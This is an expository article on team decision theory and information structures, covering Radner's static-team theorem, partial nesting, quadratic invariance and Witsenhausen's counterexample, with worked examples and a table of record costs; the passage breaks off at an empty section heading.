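# How much agents need to know about each other: team decision theory, non-classical information structures and collective safety

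## What is a team decision problem, and what is an information structure?

Team decision theory is the study of groups of agents that share one goal but act on different information. It developed in economics and control engineering, and machine learning researchers now use it too. In a typical case, a power grid, each generator has its own controller, which sees only local measurements but whose actions affect the whole grid. The main question is how much each agent has to know for the group to act as well as it can. A separate, less studied question is how much each agent has to know before anyone can prove that the group will never do a particular harmful thing.

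The economist Jacob Marschak started the subject. His *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) proposed to study organisations step by step, beginning with an especially simple kind that he called a team. In the same year Roy Radner and Marschak circulated *Team Decision Problems*, published in 1962, and their book *Economic Theory of Teams* followed in 1972. In these early problems no agent's action changed what another agent saw. Hans Witsenhausen, a control theorist at Bell Labs, studied the harder case in which one agent's action can change what another sees. His *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968) showed that a standard result about single controllers can fail when a later decision-maker does not know what an earlier one saw. According to the summary on Caltech's *Information patterns* page, his 1971 paper in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* explained why such arrangements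 can make optimal control difficult.

### The parts of a team problem

*On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (Malikopoulos, 2021) lists five elements of a team decision problem: the members, their decisions, the information each member has, one objective for all of them, and whether they communicate. The usual mathematical form is Witsenhausen's "intrinsic model", which Mahajan and Yüksel describe in *Team Decision Theory*. In this model, chance picks an outcome $\omega$, which covers everything random in the problem. Agent $i$ observes something and chooses an action $u_i$ using its policy $\gamma_i$, a rule that maps what it has observed to an action. A loss $\ell(\omega, u_1, \dots, u_N)$ depends on the outcome and everyone's actions, and the team wants policies that minimize the expected loss $J(\gamma) = E[\ell]$. The information structure specifies which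 agent knows what, and when.

Each agent in this model acts once, so a controller that acts ten times counts as ten agents. The model therefore treats memory as part of the information each agent has, such as whether the controller at step ten knows what the controller at step one saw.

Mahajan and Yüksel give a small example with three possible states. Agent 1 can tell only whether the state is state 1. Agent 2 can tell only whether it is state 3. Agent 1 chooses up or down, agent 2 chooses left or right, and the losses are these:

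| State (probability) | Up, left | Up, right | Down, left | Down, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.3) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 (0.3) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 (0.4) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the best joint policy, agent 1 plays up in state 1 and down otherwise, while agent 2 plays left in state 3 and right otherwise. The expected loss is 0.3. Although neither agent can identify state 2, a single controller who saw the full state could do no better, because the policy achieves the smallest loss in every row.

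The two agents do as well as they would with full information because of the particular losses in this example. If up-left had a loss of 0 in state 2, full information would reduce the expected loss to zero. These two agents could not achieve that, because agent 1 would have to play up in state 2 and down in state 3 but cannot tell the two states apart. So whether missing information increases the expected loss depends on the losses assigned to the outcomes as well as on who sees what.

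### Games and single controllers

A game differs from a team problem in that each player has its own cost. Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos (2025), in *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?*, give the example of freight shippers who each take the cheapest route and congest it, which raises the total cost above what a team would have paid. In a team, extra information cannot make the best achievable result worse, because the agents can agree to ignore it. In a game, the other players may respond to what a player knows, and Yüksel and Başar (2024), in *Stochastic Teams, Games, and Control under Information Constraints*, warn that even the most elementary arguments about information in teams do not always carry over to games.

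The other neighbouring case is a single controller with perfect memory. It bases all its decisions at a given time on the same data, and it never loses data. Without perfect memory, even a single controller faces a different and harder kind of problem. Witsenhausen's list of settings where these harder problems arise begins with controllers that have limited memory. It also includes large or mobile systems with several stations, where links suffer delay and noise, and communication itself, since a sender and a receiver never start with the same data.

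### Two meanings of "optimal"

A joint policy is team-optimal if no other joint policy under the same information structure has a lower expected cost. It is person-by-person optimal if no single agent can lower the cost by changing its own policy alone. Two agents who each pick a radio channel, A or B, are enough to separate the two ideas. They pay these costs:

| | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B |
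|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks A** | 0 | 3 |
| **Agent 1 picks B** | 3 | 1 |

The team-optimal choice is for both agents to choose A. Both choosing B is person-by-person optimal but not team-optimal, since the cost rises from 1 to 3 if either agent switches alone. The problem involves no uncertainty or private information. The agents are stuck only because lowering the cost requires both to switch at the same time.

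Person-by-person optimality is a Nash equilibrium among players with identical costs. Every team-optimal policy is such an equilibrium, but not every such equilibrium is team-optimal. This causes trouble in practice because a common way to attack a team problem is to fix every policy but one, improve that one, and repeat for each member until nobody can do better. If the procedure starts at both-on-B, it stays there. Baruah, Teli and Kulkarni (2026), in *Nonlocal Teams and Information Structures*, describe person-by-person optimality as what one can expect from players who have not talked beforehand. Team optimality generally requires someone, or the team together, to settle the whole joint policy in advance.

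### Who sees what: one chain, three structures

In a static team, no agent's action affects another agent's observation. The three-state example is static because both agents learn only about the random outcome. In a dynamic team, at least one agent's action affects what another observes.

Control theorists also sort information structures by what later agents know about earlier ones. In a classical structure, each agent knows everything that the agents acting before it knew. In a partially nested (or quasi-classical) structure, an agent needs to know what an earlier agent knew only if the earlier agent's action affects what the later one observes. All other structures are non-classical, meaning that some agent's observation depends on the action of another agent, but it does not know what that other agent knew.

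All three can be illustrated with a two-agent problem that Witsenhausen studied, described here as a reservoir. The water starts at a distance $x_0$ from its target level. The first agent measures $x_0$ exactly and pumps an amount $u_1$, which moves the water to $x_1 = x_0 + u_1$. The second agent then releases $u_2$, leaving $x_2 = x_1 - u_2$. The team's cost is $k^2 u_1^2 + x_2^2$, which penalizes pumping and the final distance from the target but not releasing, and $k$ sets how heavily pumping counts. If the starting level and the measurement noise are Gaussian (follow bell curves), this is a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, because its dynamics are linear and its cost is quadratic. The three versions differ only in what the second agent sees.

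If the second agent sees $x_0$ and a noisy reading of the water after pumping, it knows everything the first agent knew, so the structure is classical. The problem is also trivial, because the first agent can do nothing, the second can release $x_0$, and the cost is zero.

If the second agent instead sees a noisy reading taken *before* the first agent pumps, it no longer knows $x_0$ exactly, so the structure is not classical. It is still partially nested, because that condition concerns only agents whose observations another agent has affected, and the pumping does not affect this reading. Every static team is partially nested for the same reason. When two agents act once each, a structure can be partially nested without being classical only if neither agent's action affects what the other observes. A third agent allows more interesting cases. For example, the third agent might work on a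 separate reservoir and see nothing of the first two, while the second still knows everything the first knew.

In the last case, the second agent sees only a noisy reading taken *after* the pumping, $y = x_1 + v$, where $v$ is the noise. The first agent's action now affects the reading, and the second agent does not know $x_0$. This information structure is non-classical, and it is the one in Witsenhausen's counterexample. The first agent's pumping both moves the water and determines how much the second agent can learn from its gauge. Choosing an action partly for what it will reveal to another agent is called signalling. An action that is good for moving the water may be poor for signalling, and vice versa.

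Papers define these terms differently. Malikopoulos reserves "classical" for teams whose members all receive and remember the same information, and describes partial nesting as overlap between some members' information. Overlap alone is too weak for the main results about partially nested teams, which rely on the affected agent being able to work out what the earlier agent did and subtract its effect. It can do this only if it knows what the earlier agent knew. *Dynamic Teams and Decentralized Control Problems with Substitutable Actions* (2016) states the stronger condition most plainly: a member whose information depends on a colleague's decision must also have all the information that the colleague had.

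### Teams that act over time

Most computer science work on teams uses a discrete model called the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) defines it over a fixed number of steps. At each step the world is in some state, and each agent receives its own observation, whose probabilities depend on the state. Each agent picks an action based on what it has observed so far and anything the others have shared. The joint action produces one common reward and sets the probabilities of the next state, and the team maximises the expected total reward. With $n$ agents and $H$ steps, the intrinsic model of the same problem has $n \times H$ agents. If actions affect the state, other agents observe the results, and the agents share nothing, the information structure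 will usually be non-classical.

Sharing divides each agent's knowledge into common information, which all agents know at a given time, and private information, which only that agent knows. Later methods build on this split with an imaginary coordinator who sees only the common information and tells each agent how to use its private information.

### What one agent can know about another

"Knowing about the others" can mean at least five things. An agent may know what another has observed, what it has done, what policy it follows, what model of the world it has, or what goal it pursues.

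An information structure specifies only the first two, and an agent can have one without the other. Mahajan and Yüksel distinguish teams that share all measurements and all actions from teams that share measurements only, and from teams where each member learns the others' actions after a delay but not their measurements. How much an action reveals depends on the policy that produced it. Suppose the second agent at the reservoir learns how much the first one pumped, but not $x_0$. If the first agent's policy is to remove half of any deviation, then $u_1 = -x_0/2$, and the second agent can recover $x_0$ exactly by multiplying $u_1$ by $-2$. If the policy is to do nothing, the action is always zero and the second agent learns nothing from it.

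Being wrong about another agent's policy can be worse than not seeing its action. Suppose the second agent observes only $x_0 = 4$ and believes that the first agent has removed half. It releases 2. If the first agent did nothing, the water ends 2 above target, even though the second agent observed $x_0$ perfectly.

Team theorists mostly take the last three kinds of knowledge for granted. The common goal is part of the definition of a team, and Mahajan and Yüksel also include agreement on the possible actions and policies and on the probabilities. In *Dynamic Teams and Decentralized Control Problems with Substitutable Actions*, every member knows how observations arise, what the costs are and how likely random events are. The team settles its joint policy beforehand, so each agent also knows the others' policies. These assumptions are reasonable for an engineer who builds every controller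 in the system, but much less reasonable for agents that strangers built separately.

### An optimal policy is not a safety guarantee

A team's decision rules are optimal if they minimize average loss. A low average loss does not prove that no possible run produces a forbidden outcome, so it is not a safety guarantee.

In the non-classical reservoir, the policy with the lower expected cost can be the less safe one. Witsenhausen used two simple joint policies to put an upper bound on the optimal cost. In the first, the first agent pumps away the whole deviation and the second does nothing. The water always ends exactly on target, at an average cost of $k^2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the starting level. In the second, the first agent does nothing and the second releases the amount its gauge reads. The water then misses the target by the gauge's error, and the average cost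 is 1 if the noise has variance 1. With $k = 0.4$ and $\sigma = 5$, the first policy costs 4 on average and the second costs 1, so a team that minimises expected cost prefers the second. But Gaussian noise has no upper limit. The water misses by more than 3 on about one run in 370, and over enough runs it will eventually top a wall of any fixed height. An engineer who has to rule out flooding must therefore choose the first of these two policies, even though its average cost is four times as high.

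The two aims also require different knowledge. Under the safe policy, the second agent needs no gauge. The first agent needs an exact measurement of $x_0$ and must be sure that the second will leave the water alone, so it needs to know the second agent's policy but not what that agent observes. Baruah and colleagues still described Witsenhausen's problem, which is to find the team-optimal policy for the same chain, as unsolved in June 2026.

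Minimising expected cost subject to constraints that every run must satisfy combines both aims in a single problem. Evstigneev, Vanaei and Zhitlukhin (2025), in *Team Problems and Stochastic Programming*, do nearly this, with constraints that must hold with probability one. They assume that as long as earlier agents have met their constraints, the next agent can always meet its own by changing only its own decision, which they describe as switching to a safe mode. Each agent in their model knows everything its predecessors knew, which helps it make the switch. In a non-classical team, an agent may have a safe action available but lack the information to identify it.

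## When can agents act optimally without sharing everything they know?

Agents with a common goal can sometimes find their best joint policy without sharing most of their observations. Theorists understand two cases well, static teams and partially nested ones. If the loss is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian, the best policies in both cases are linear, meaning each agent multiplies its observations by fixed numbers and adds the results.

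### Static teams

Radner proved the result for static teams in 1962, in the published version of Radner and Marschak's *Team Decision Problems*. His theorem gives conditions under which a person-by-person optimal policy must also be team-optimal. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) restates them. The loss $\ell(\omega, u_1, \dots, u_N)$ has to be convex and differentiable in the joint action for almost every outcome $\omega$, and some technical quantities have to be finite. (A loss is convex if averaging two joint actions never costs more than the average of their two costs.) The team then only has to find policies that satisfy one condition per agent:

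$$E\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_i} \,\Big|\, y_i\right] = 0,$$

where $y_i$ is what agent $i$ observes. In words, given what it has seen, no agent expects to gain from a small change in its own action.

This is enough because any joint change is a combination of individual changes. If the cost is smooth and has zero slope in each agent's own direction, it has zero slope in every joint direction, and a convex cost with zero slope is at its minimum. The two agents who got stuck on radio channel B had no smooth path from B to A. Convexity alone would not have helped them. Suppose two agents each pick a number, and the cost is $3|u_1-u_2| + |u_1+u_2|$. This cost is convex, and it reaches its minimum of 0 when both pick 0. But if both pick 1, the cost is 2, and either agent would raise it by moving alone, because the cost has a sharp crease where the two numbers are equal.

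Radner's finiteness requirement fails in some applications, and Krainak and colleagues later replaced it with a weaker one. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) showed that the loss need not be convex for every outcome, as long as it is convex after averaging over what remains unknown given all the agents' observations.

With a quadratic loss and Gaussian randomness, the conditions turn into ordinary linear equations, because the best guess of one Gaussian quantity from another is a multiple of it. Write the loss as $\tfrac12 u^\top Q u + u^\top S \xi$, where $\xi$ collects everything random and has mean zero, and let agent $i$ play $A_i y_i$. The equations, which Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, derive in full, are

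$$\sum_j Q_{ij} A_j \,\mathrm{Cov}(y_j, y_i) = -S_i \,\mathrm{Cov}(\xi, y_i) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

If $Q$ is positive definite, they have exactly one solution, which is the best joint policy, linear or not. But *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general static team problem is NP-hard.

### How much is pooling worth?

A small example shows how much agents can lose by keeping their readings private. A target $\theta$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Two agents each see $\theta$ plus their own independent noise, also of variance 1, and they pay

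$$(u_1 + u_2 - \theta)^2 + u_1^2 + u_2^2.$$

The two agents want their actions to add up to the target $\theta$ while keeping their effort low. Agent 1's best action $u_1$, given its reading $y_1$, satisfies $2u_1 + E[u_2 \mid y_1] = E[\theta \mid y_1]$. Half the variance of its reading is noise, so its best guess of both $\theta$ and the other agent's reading is $y_1/2$. If both agents set their actions to $a$ times their readings, the condition becomes $2a + a/2 = 1/2$, so $a = 0.2$.

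| What each agent knows | Best action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0$ | 1 |
| Its own reading | $0.2\,y_i$ | 0.6 |
| Both readings | $(y_1+y_2)/9$ | 0.556 |
| The target itself | $\theta/3$ | 0.333 |

Pooling the readings lowers the loss by 0.444 compared with knowing nothing. Using only private readings lowers it by 0.4, which is 90% as much. The agents' main limitation is the accuracy of their instruments, since knowing the target exactly would lower the loss far more than pooling does.

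The agents can also reach this policy by taking turns to improve, the procedure that failed on the radio channels. If agent 2 starts by doing nothing, agent 1's best multiplier is 0.25. Agent 2's best response is then 0.1875, followed by 0.203 for agent 1 and 0.199 for agent 2. Both multipliers converge to 0.2.

The amount of noise makes little difference to this result. If the noise has variance $s$, agents who act on their private readings get a fraction $\frac{3(s+2)}{2(2s+3)}$ of the gain from pooling. This fraction falls from 1 when the readings are perfect toward three quarters as the noise grows.

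Radner's theorem makes the best use of private information easy to find, but it doesn't guarantee that private information is enough. Suppose there are two independent targets, agent 1 sees only the first, agent 2 sees only the second, and each has to match the one the *other* agent sees. This is still a static team with quadratic costs, so the theorem applies and the best policies are linear. But neither agent's reading tells it anything about the target it has to match, so both play zero and get none of the gain that sharing their readings would bring.

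Evstigneev and colleagues have a way to measure the difference more information would make, at least for convex teams whose agents do not affect what others observe. They replace the rule that an agent may act only on what it has seen with a penalty for acting on anything else. When the penalties are set correctly, a team whose agents could see everything would still do best if each acted only on its own information. They call these penalties "shadow prices on information", and a high one means that an agent would gain from knowing more.

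As in the reservoir example, a team with a low average cost can still have a bad run. In the example with one target, the agents' total misses the target by more than 2 in about one run in 390 when they keep their readings private, and in about one in 580 when they pool them.

### When actions change what others see

Dynamic teams are harder because agent 1's policy affects what agent 2 learns. If agent 1 uses a nonlinear policy, agent 2's observations may not be Gaussian, and the expected cost may not be convex in agent 1's policy even though the cost is quadratic in the actions.

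Ho and Chu found a large class of dynamic teams that avoid the problem. They write what agent $i$ knows as

$$z_i = H_i \xi + \sum_j D_{ij} u_j,$$

where $H_i\xi$ is the part due to chance and the $D_{ij}u_j$ are the traces of earlier agents' actions. In this notation, partial nesting means that agent $i$ can work out $z_j$ from $z_i$ whenever agent $j$'s action affects $z_i$, directly or through others. Ho and Chu proved that a partially nested LQG team has exactly one optimal joint policy and that it is linear.

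The proof works because the second agent can subtract the effect of the first agent's action from its own observation. In the reservoir example, suppose the first agent has a noisy gauge too. Its gauge reads 10, and the agreed policy is to remove 30% of the reading, so it pumps out 3. The second agent's gauge then reads 6.2. The second agent knows the first reading and the policy, so it can work out that the first agent removed 3 and add this back to get 9.2, which is what its gauge would have shown if nobody had pumped. It would get the same 9.2 under any other agreed policy, so the first agent's action doesn't affect what the second agent ends up knowing.

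Ho and Chu convert the team to a static one in layers. Agents with no predecessors already have static information. The agents they affect subtract the effects of their predecessors' actions from what they observe, which gives them static information too. Each later layer does the same until the whole team is static and Radner's theorem applies. *A Convex Information Relaxation for Constrained Decentralized Control Design Problems* (2017) states explicitly that this subtraction also removes any reason to signal. An agent cannot use its actions to tell a successor anything the successor does not already know.

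Partial nesting can require much less than full sharing. One of Ho and Chu's examples is a chain of command in which subordinates know what their superiors knew, but branches at the same level never need to communicate. Another has three linked systems in a row, each with its own controller. Neighbouring controllers have to share their data within one step, because an action in one system takes one step to affect the readings in the next. The controllers at the two ends can take two steps to share data, because their actions affect each other's readings only through the middle system.

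### Messages have to keep up with effects

The three linked systems suggest a practical rule: news of what an agent knew has to arrive no later than the effects of what it did. Rotkowitz, Cogill and Lall, in *A Simple Condition for the Convexity of Optimal Control over Networks*, stated it for linear systems in 2005. Let $p_{ij}$ be the time before an action at subsystem $j$ can affect a measurement at $i$, and $t_{ij}$ the time before controller $i$ can use a measurement from $j$. If messages take the quickest available route, the condition is

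$$p_{ij} \ge t_{ij} \quad \text{for every pair.}$$

One of their examples is a formation of aircraft, which disturb one another at the speed of sound. Two aircraft 340 metres apart have about a second to exchange data before one disturbs the other, which is plenty for a radio. Surprisingly, slow computers make the condition easier to meet, because a controller can send its raw measurement immediately but can't act until it has finished computing.

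The rule is a special case of a condition called quadratic invariance, which Rotkowitz and Lall (2005), in *A Characterization of Convex Problems in Decentralized Control*, introduced. Let $G$ be the linear map from actions to measurements and $K$ the map from measurements to actions, which is what the engineer designs. The information structure restricts $K$ to a set $S$. For instance, if controller 2 may not use measurement 1, that entry of $K$ has to be zero. The set is quadratically invariant if

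$$KGK \in S \quad \text{for every } K \in S.$$

The product $KGK$ describes a path in which one controller uses a measurement, its action changes a second measurement, and another controller reads that second measurement. Quadratic invariance requires that, whenever such a path exists, the last controller can also use the first measurement directly. Rotkowitz (2008), in *On Information Structures, Convexity, and Linear Optimality*, proved that this condition is equivalent to partial nesting wherever both apply. Checking a structure takes one small test for each combination of two measurements and two actions, so ten subsystems with one measurement and one action each need 10,000 tests, which a computer can run quickly. If each controller sees only its own subsystem, the structure satisfies quadratic invariance only when the subsystems do not affect one another.

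The benefit is convexity. Actions feed back into measurements, so the performance of the whole system depends on the sum

$$M = K + KGK + KGKGK + \dots$$

The cost is convex in $M$ but not in $K$. Quadratic invariance keeps every term of the sum inside $S$, so an engineer can search $S$ for the best $M$ and then recover $K$ from it. Lessard and Lall (2016), in *Convexity of Decentralized Controller Synthesis*, proved the converse, that if the structure is not quadratically invariant, the set of parameters that this kind of method searches is not convex. Rotkowitz points out that some of these problems still have linear solutions for particular costs, including Witsenhausen's problem for some values of its constants. An engineer can also change the structure, and Rotkowitz and Martins (2011), in *On the Nearest Quadratically Invariant Information Constraint*, studied how to find the closest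 quadratically invariant one.

The convexity result covers any norm, including the largest output that bounded disturbances can cause. Finding the linear controllers that minimize this worst case is therefore a convex problem in a quadratically invariant team. This matters for safety because a limit on the largest output holds on every run in which the disturbances stay within their bound. Nonlinear controllers may still do better. Rotkowitz cites an example by Stoorvogel in which one does, even though a single controller sees everything. The guarantee that linear policies are the best of all policies depends on average quadratic cost and Gaussian noise.

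That guarantee no longer holds if messages arrive too late. *Policy Improvement From Private Information For Decentralized LQG Teams* (Nguyen and Malikopoulos, 2026) studies two agents that affect a common state at every step but share their observations and actions only after a delay of two or more steps. In one example with a five-step delay, changing only how each agent used the data it had not yet shared reduced the cost of a reasonable linear policy by 28%. Nobody knows how far the result is from the best possible, because nobody knows how to find even the best linear policy for such teams.

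### An extra message can make the problem harder

*Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (You and Zhang, 2026) shows that more sharing can move a team further from the easy case. The agents in the paper start with some fixed pattern of sharing and can share more at a penalty, on a schedule they settle in advance.

The clearest example is another version of the reservoir. The first agent sees the starting level $x_0$, pumps, and then takes a noisy reading of the new level. The second agent sees nothing. This team is partially nested, since nobody's action affects anything the second agent sees. Now let the first agent send its *second* reading without penalty, while every other message carries too large a penalty to be worth sending. The second agent receives a number that depends on the pumping, but it cannot subtract the pumping because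 it does not know $x_0$, so the extra message has turned an easy problem into Witsenhausen's.

The team is still better off with the message. With $k = 0.4$ and $\sigma = 5$, as before, the best policy without it has a cost of about 3.4, while a team that has it can reduce the cost to 1 by letting the second agent release whatever the reading shows. But because the message gives the second agent some information and not enough, the team can no longer be sure that a linear policy is best, and it has no simple way to find the best policy. If the first agent sent $x_0$ too, the structure would be classical and the cost would be zero.

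You and Zhang give two conditions under which no extra message can do this to a partially nested team:

- Agents never share or reuse an action that has no effect on the system.
- Every action that does affect the system also shows up in at least one other agent's next observation.

The first condition matters because an agent can use an action with no other effect to send a message with almost no penalty. In one of You and Zhang's examples, the first agent knows $x_0$ and is penalized by the square of its own action, whose only effect is to send a message to the second agent. The first agent can send $x_0/2$ and the second can double it. Sending $x_0/4$ works just as well and reduces the penalty, and the first agent can keep shrinking the message indefinitely. But sending exactly zero conveys nothing, so there is no best policy.

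Under the second condition, partial nesting, if an agent's action affects what another agent observes next, the other agent must know everything the first one knew. In You and Zhang's model, one agent's private data can reach another only through what everybody shares, so every agent able to affect the system must already be making everything it knows public within one step. Extra messages are harmless in such a team because they can only deliver the same data slightly sooner.

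Sharing information sooner can still be worthwhile when it carries a penalty. In You and Zhang's example with two agents and two steps, each agent can share a reading immediately, for a penalty of 0.2, instead of one step later. The best of the 16 possible schedules immediately shares agent 1's reading at the first step and agent 2's at the second. The schedule has to be fixed beforehand or depend only on what everyone knows. If an agent uses its private data to decide whether to share, its silence also conveys information, and the information structure may no longer be nested.

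### What these results assume

Linear policies are optimal because costs are quadratic and noise is Gaussian. Ho and Chu note that the subtraction step requires neither assumption, so a partially nested team with non-quadratic costs still reduces to a static team, though that static team may be hard to solve.

Another assumption is that each agent receives everything its predecessors knew, without errors, and remembers it. These records grow over time, although in many LQG problems a short summary of them is enough. If a record is noisy or incomplete, the agent cannot exactly subtract the effects of its predecessors' actions from its data.

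The strongest assumptions are about the agents. They need all the shared knowledge that team theorists usually take for granted, including one another's policies. Those policies must also be deterministic. Ho and Chu point out that if an agent randomises, others can no longer work out what it did from what it knew. An agent that departs from the agreed policy causes the same problem. Suppose the first agent at the reservoir reads 10 but removes 5 rather than the agreed 3. The second agent's gauge now shows 4.2. It adds back the agreed 3 and gets 7.2 instead of the correct 9.2, though its data may look normal.

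Sharing actions as well as observations prevents this error. You and Zhang use a stricter form of partial nesting, in which an affected agent also knows what its predecessors did, and prove that under their conditions the extra data does not lower the optimal cost. A team that sticks to its agreement does not need a log of actions, but if the first agent departs from the agreement, the log lets the second agent add back the 5 that the first actually removed.

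## What changes when an agent cannot see what earlier agents saw?

The results for partially nested teams rest on one step, in which an agent subtracts the effects of its predecessors' actions from its own data. The second agent cannot do this in Witsenhausen's counterexample, the non-classical version of the reservoir. The first agent moves the water from $X_0$, which has standard deviation $\sigma$, to $X_1$. The second sees only $Y = X_1 + N$, where the noise $N$ has variance 1, and releases its best guess of $X_1$. The team minimises

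$$k^2 E[(X_1 - X_0)^2] + E[(X_1 - u_2(Y))^2],$$

which is the price of the first agent's effort plus the second agent's squared error. Most researchers test their methods at $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$. Effort is cheap at this benchmark, and the starting level varies five times as much as the gauge's noise.

### Why the first agent gains by encoding

If the second agent's gauge reads 6.2, the water may have started at 6 and stayed there, or started at 10 and come down to 7, with noise accounting for the gap between the true level and the reading. Partial nesting fails because the pumping affects the reading, but the second agent cannot determine $X_0$ from it.

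The first agent can still help by signalling, since it controls which values $X_1$ takes. If the water can stand anywhere over a wide range, the second agent's average squared error is close to 1. If the first agent leaves the water only at a few widely spaced levels, the second can usually tell which level it is without having to learn $X_0$, and its error almost disappears.

The incentive can be written down exactly. Let $R(u)$ be the second agent's expected squared error when the water stands at $u$. After seeing $x_0$, the first agent should choose the $x_1$ that minimises

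$$k^2(x_1 - x_0)^2 + R(x_1).$$

$R$ is low near the levels the second agent expects, so the first agent pumps towards the nearest of them. The second agent expects those levels because the first agent pumps there. Very different joint policies can be self-consistent in this way.

### The best linear pair costs 0.96

The obvious thing to try is a linear policy, in which the first agent leaves a fixed fraction $t$ of the deviation, so that $X_1 = tX_0$. $X_1$ is then Gaussian, and the second agent's best guess is a multiple of its reading. At the benchmark $k^2\sigma^2 = 1$, which makes the cost

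$$J(t) = (1-t)^2 + \frac{t^2}{t^2 + 0.04}.$$

Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, solve this case by factoring. The slope of $J$ is zero when

$$(t^2 - t + 0.04)(t^3 + 0.04t - 0.04) = 0.$$

The first factor has roots at about 0.958 and 0.042. At both roots $t^2 + 0.04 = t$, so the second agent's error is $t$ and the total cost is $(1-t)^2 + t = 1 - t + t^2 = 0.96$. The second factor has one root, at about 0.303, where the cost has a local maximum of 1.18.

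The best linear team therefore either leaves the water almost alone or pumps nearly all the deviation away. Neither does much better than a first agent that does nothing, which gives a cost of $25/26$, or 0.9615. Compromises are worse. Removing half the deviation costs 1.11, because the first agent's effort adds to the cost and the second agent still faces a range of levels much wider than its noise. Methods for convex problems fail here because a policy halfway between two equally good ones is worse than either.

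Both linear pairs are person-by-person optimal, even against nonlinear alternatives, because each agent's best reply to a linear policy is also linear. A team whose agents take turns improving their policies can therefore get stuck at 0.96, just as the two agents got stuck on radio channel B. In *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025) write the conditions for person-by-person optimality as two integral equations and argue that these have exactly one solution. That cannot be true at the benchmark, because both linear pairs satisfy the equations there. The argument needs $k$ to be large.

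### Two levels cost 0.404

Witsenhausen's nonlinear policy has the first agent pump the water to $+5$ if it starts above target and to $-5$ if it starts below. For levels at $\pm h$, the average squared move is

$$h^2 - 2h\,E|X_0| + \sigma^2, \qquad E|X_0| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 3.99.$$

With $h = 5$ this is about 10.1, and multiplying by $k^2 = 0.04$ gives an effort cost of 0.4042. The second agent needs only the sign of its reading. It gets the sign wrong when noise greater than 5 pushes the reading past zero, which happens about three times in ten million runs. It then misses by 10, so these mistakes add $100 \times 0.0000003$, or 0.00003, to the average cost. The total is 0.404, less than half the cost of the best linear pair.

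The second agent can do very slightly better by releasing $5\tanh(5y)$ instead of jumping from $-5$ to $5$, because a reading near zero leaves it unsure. Changing the levels helps more. The effort is smallest when $h$ equals the average size of the deviation, 3.99. Moving the levels to $\pm 3.99$ makes mistakes more common but lowers the total to 0.365.

### More levels, and then sloped ones

With two levels, the first agent still wastes effort, because it has to move water that starts near zero by about 4. With evenly spaced levels a distance $d$ apart, the first agent in effect rounds the starting deviation to the nearest multiple of $d$ and pumps only the remainder. The average squared move is then $d^2/12$. The second agent picks the level nearest its reading and is wrong when the noise exceeds $d/2$. With $d = 6.5$, effort contributes about 0.141 and mistakes about 0.049, for a total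 cost of 0.19. Deng and Ho found a policy with almost the same cost, 0.1926, by a computer search over step functions.

| Policy at $k = 0.2$, $\sigma = 5$ | Effort | Error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second agent also knows $X_0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First agent pumps everything away | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First agent does nothing | 0 | 0.9615 | 0.9615 |
| Best linear pair (removing 4.2%) | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.9600 |
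| Two levels at ±5 | 0.4042 | 0.00002 | 0.4043 |
| Two levels at ±3.99 | 0.3634 | 0.0016 | 0.3650 |
| Deng and Ho's steps | 0.1395 | 0.0531 | 0.1926 |
| Sloped steps, four on each side of zero | 0.1348 | 0.0321 | 0.1669 |

Later searches found that the steps should slope slightly. Baglietto, Parisini and Zoppoli discovered this in 2001 with neural networks, which reached 0.1701. To see why a slope helps, suppose the first agent leaves a small fraction $s$ of the remainder in place, and the second still releases the exact level. The effort falls from $k^2 d^2/12$ to $(1-s)^2 k^2 d^2/12$, and the leftover water adds $s^2 d^2/12$. For small $s$ the saving is proportional to $s$ and the added error only to $s^2$, so a small enough slope always reduces the total. If mistaken levels become no more common, the best $s$ is $k^2/(1+k^2)$, or about 4%.

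Also in 2001, Lee, Lau and Ho reached 0.1673 with seven sloped steps, centred near 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9. Li, Marden and Shamma lowered the figure to 0.16708 in 2009. In 2012, Kron, Gattami and colleagues reached 0.16692462 in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, without assuming that the policy had steps. They restricted the water to a fine grid of levels and improved the two agents in turn. To avoid poor local solutions, they started at $k = 3$, where the first agent does almost nothing, and gradually lowered $k$ to 0.2, using each solution as the starting point for the next. Steps appeared when $k$ fell to between 0.4 and 0.6.

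The number of steps hardly affects the cost, which is between 0.16692 and 0.16695 with three, three and a half or four steps on each side of zero (the half is a step centred on zero). Doubling the grid to its final size of 12,801 points lowered the cost by only 0.000005. Tseng and Tang improved the result slightly in 2017 with a local search, and the best known cost is still about 0.167. Telsang and colleagues report 0.16 for one set of levels, but this is not a new record. They used a seven-point approximation to the integrals, which they acknowledge is inexact for policies with jumps, and those levels did not solve their approximate equations.

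A policy with a lower average cost can make large mistakes more often. If the first agent does nothing, the second misses by more than 6 about once in a billion runs. If the first agent uses flat levels 6.5 apart and the second picks the nearest, the team misses by a whole step about once in 870 runs, though its average cost is a fifth as high. The safe policy of pumping everything away hits the target on every run, at a cost of 1. If the noise could never exceed 3, levels 6 apart would also hit the target on every run, with an effort of 0.12.

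### How the slope depends on the price of effort

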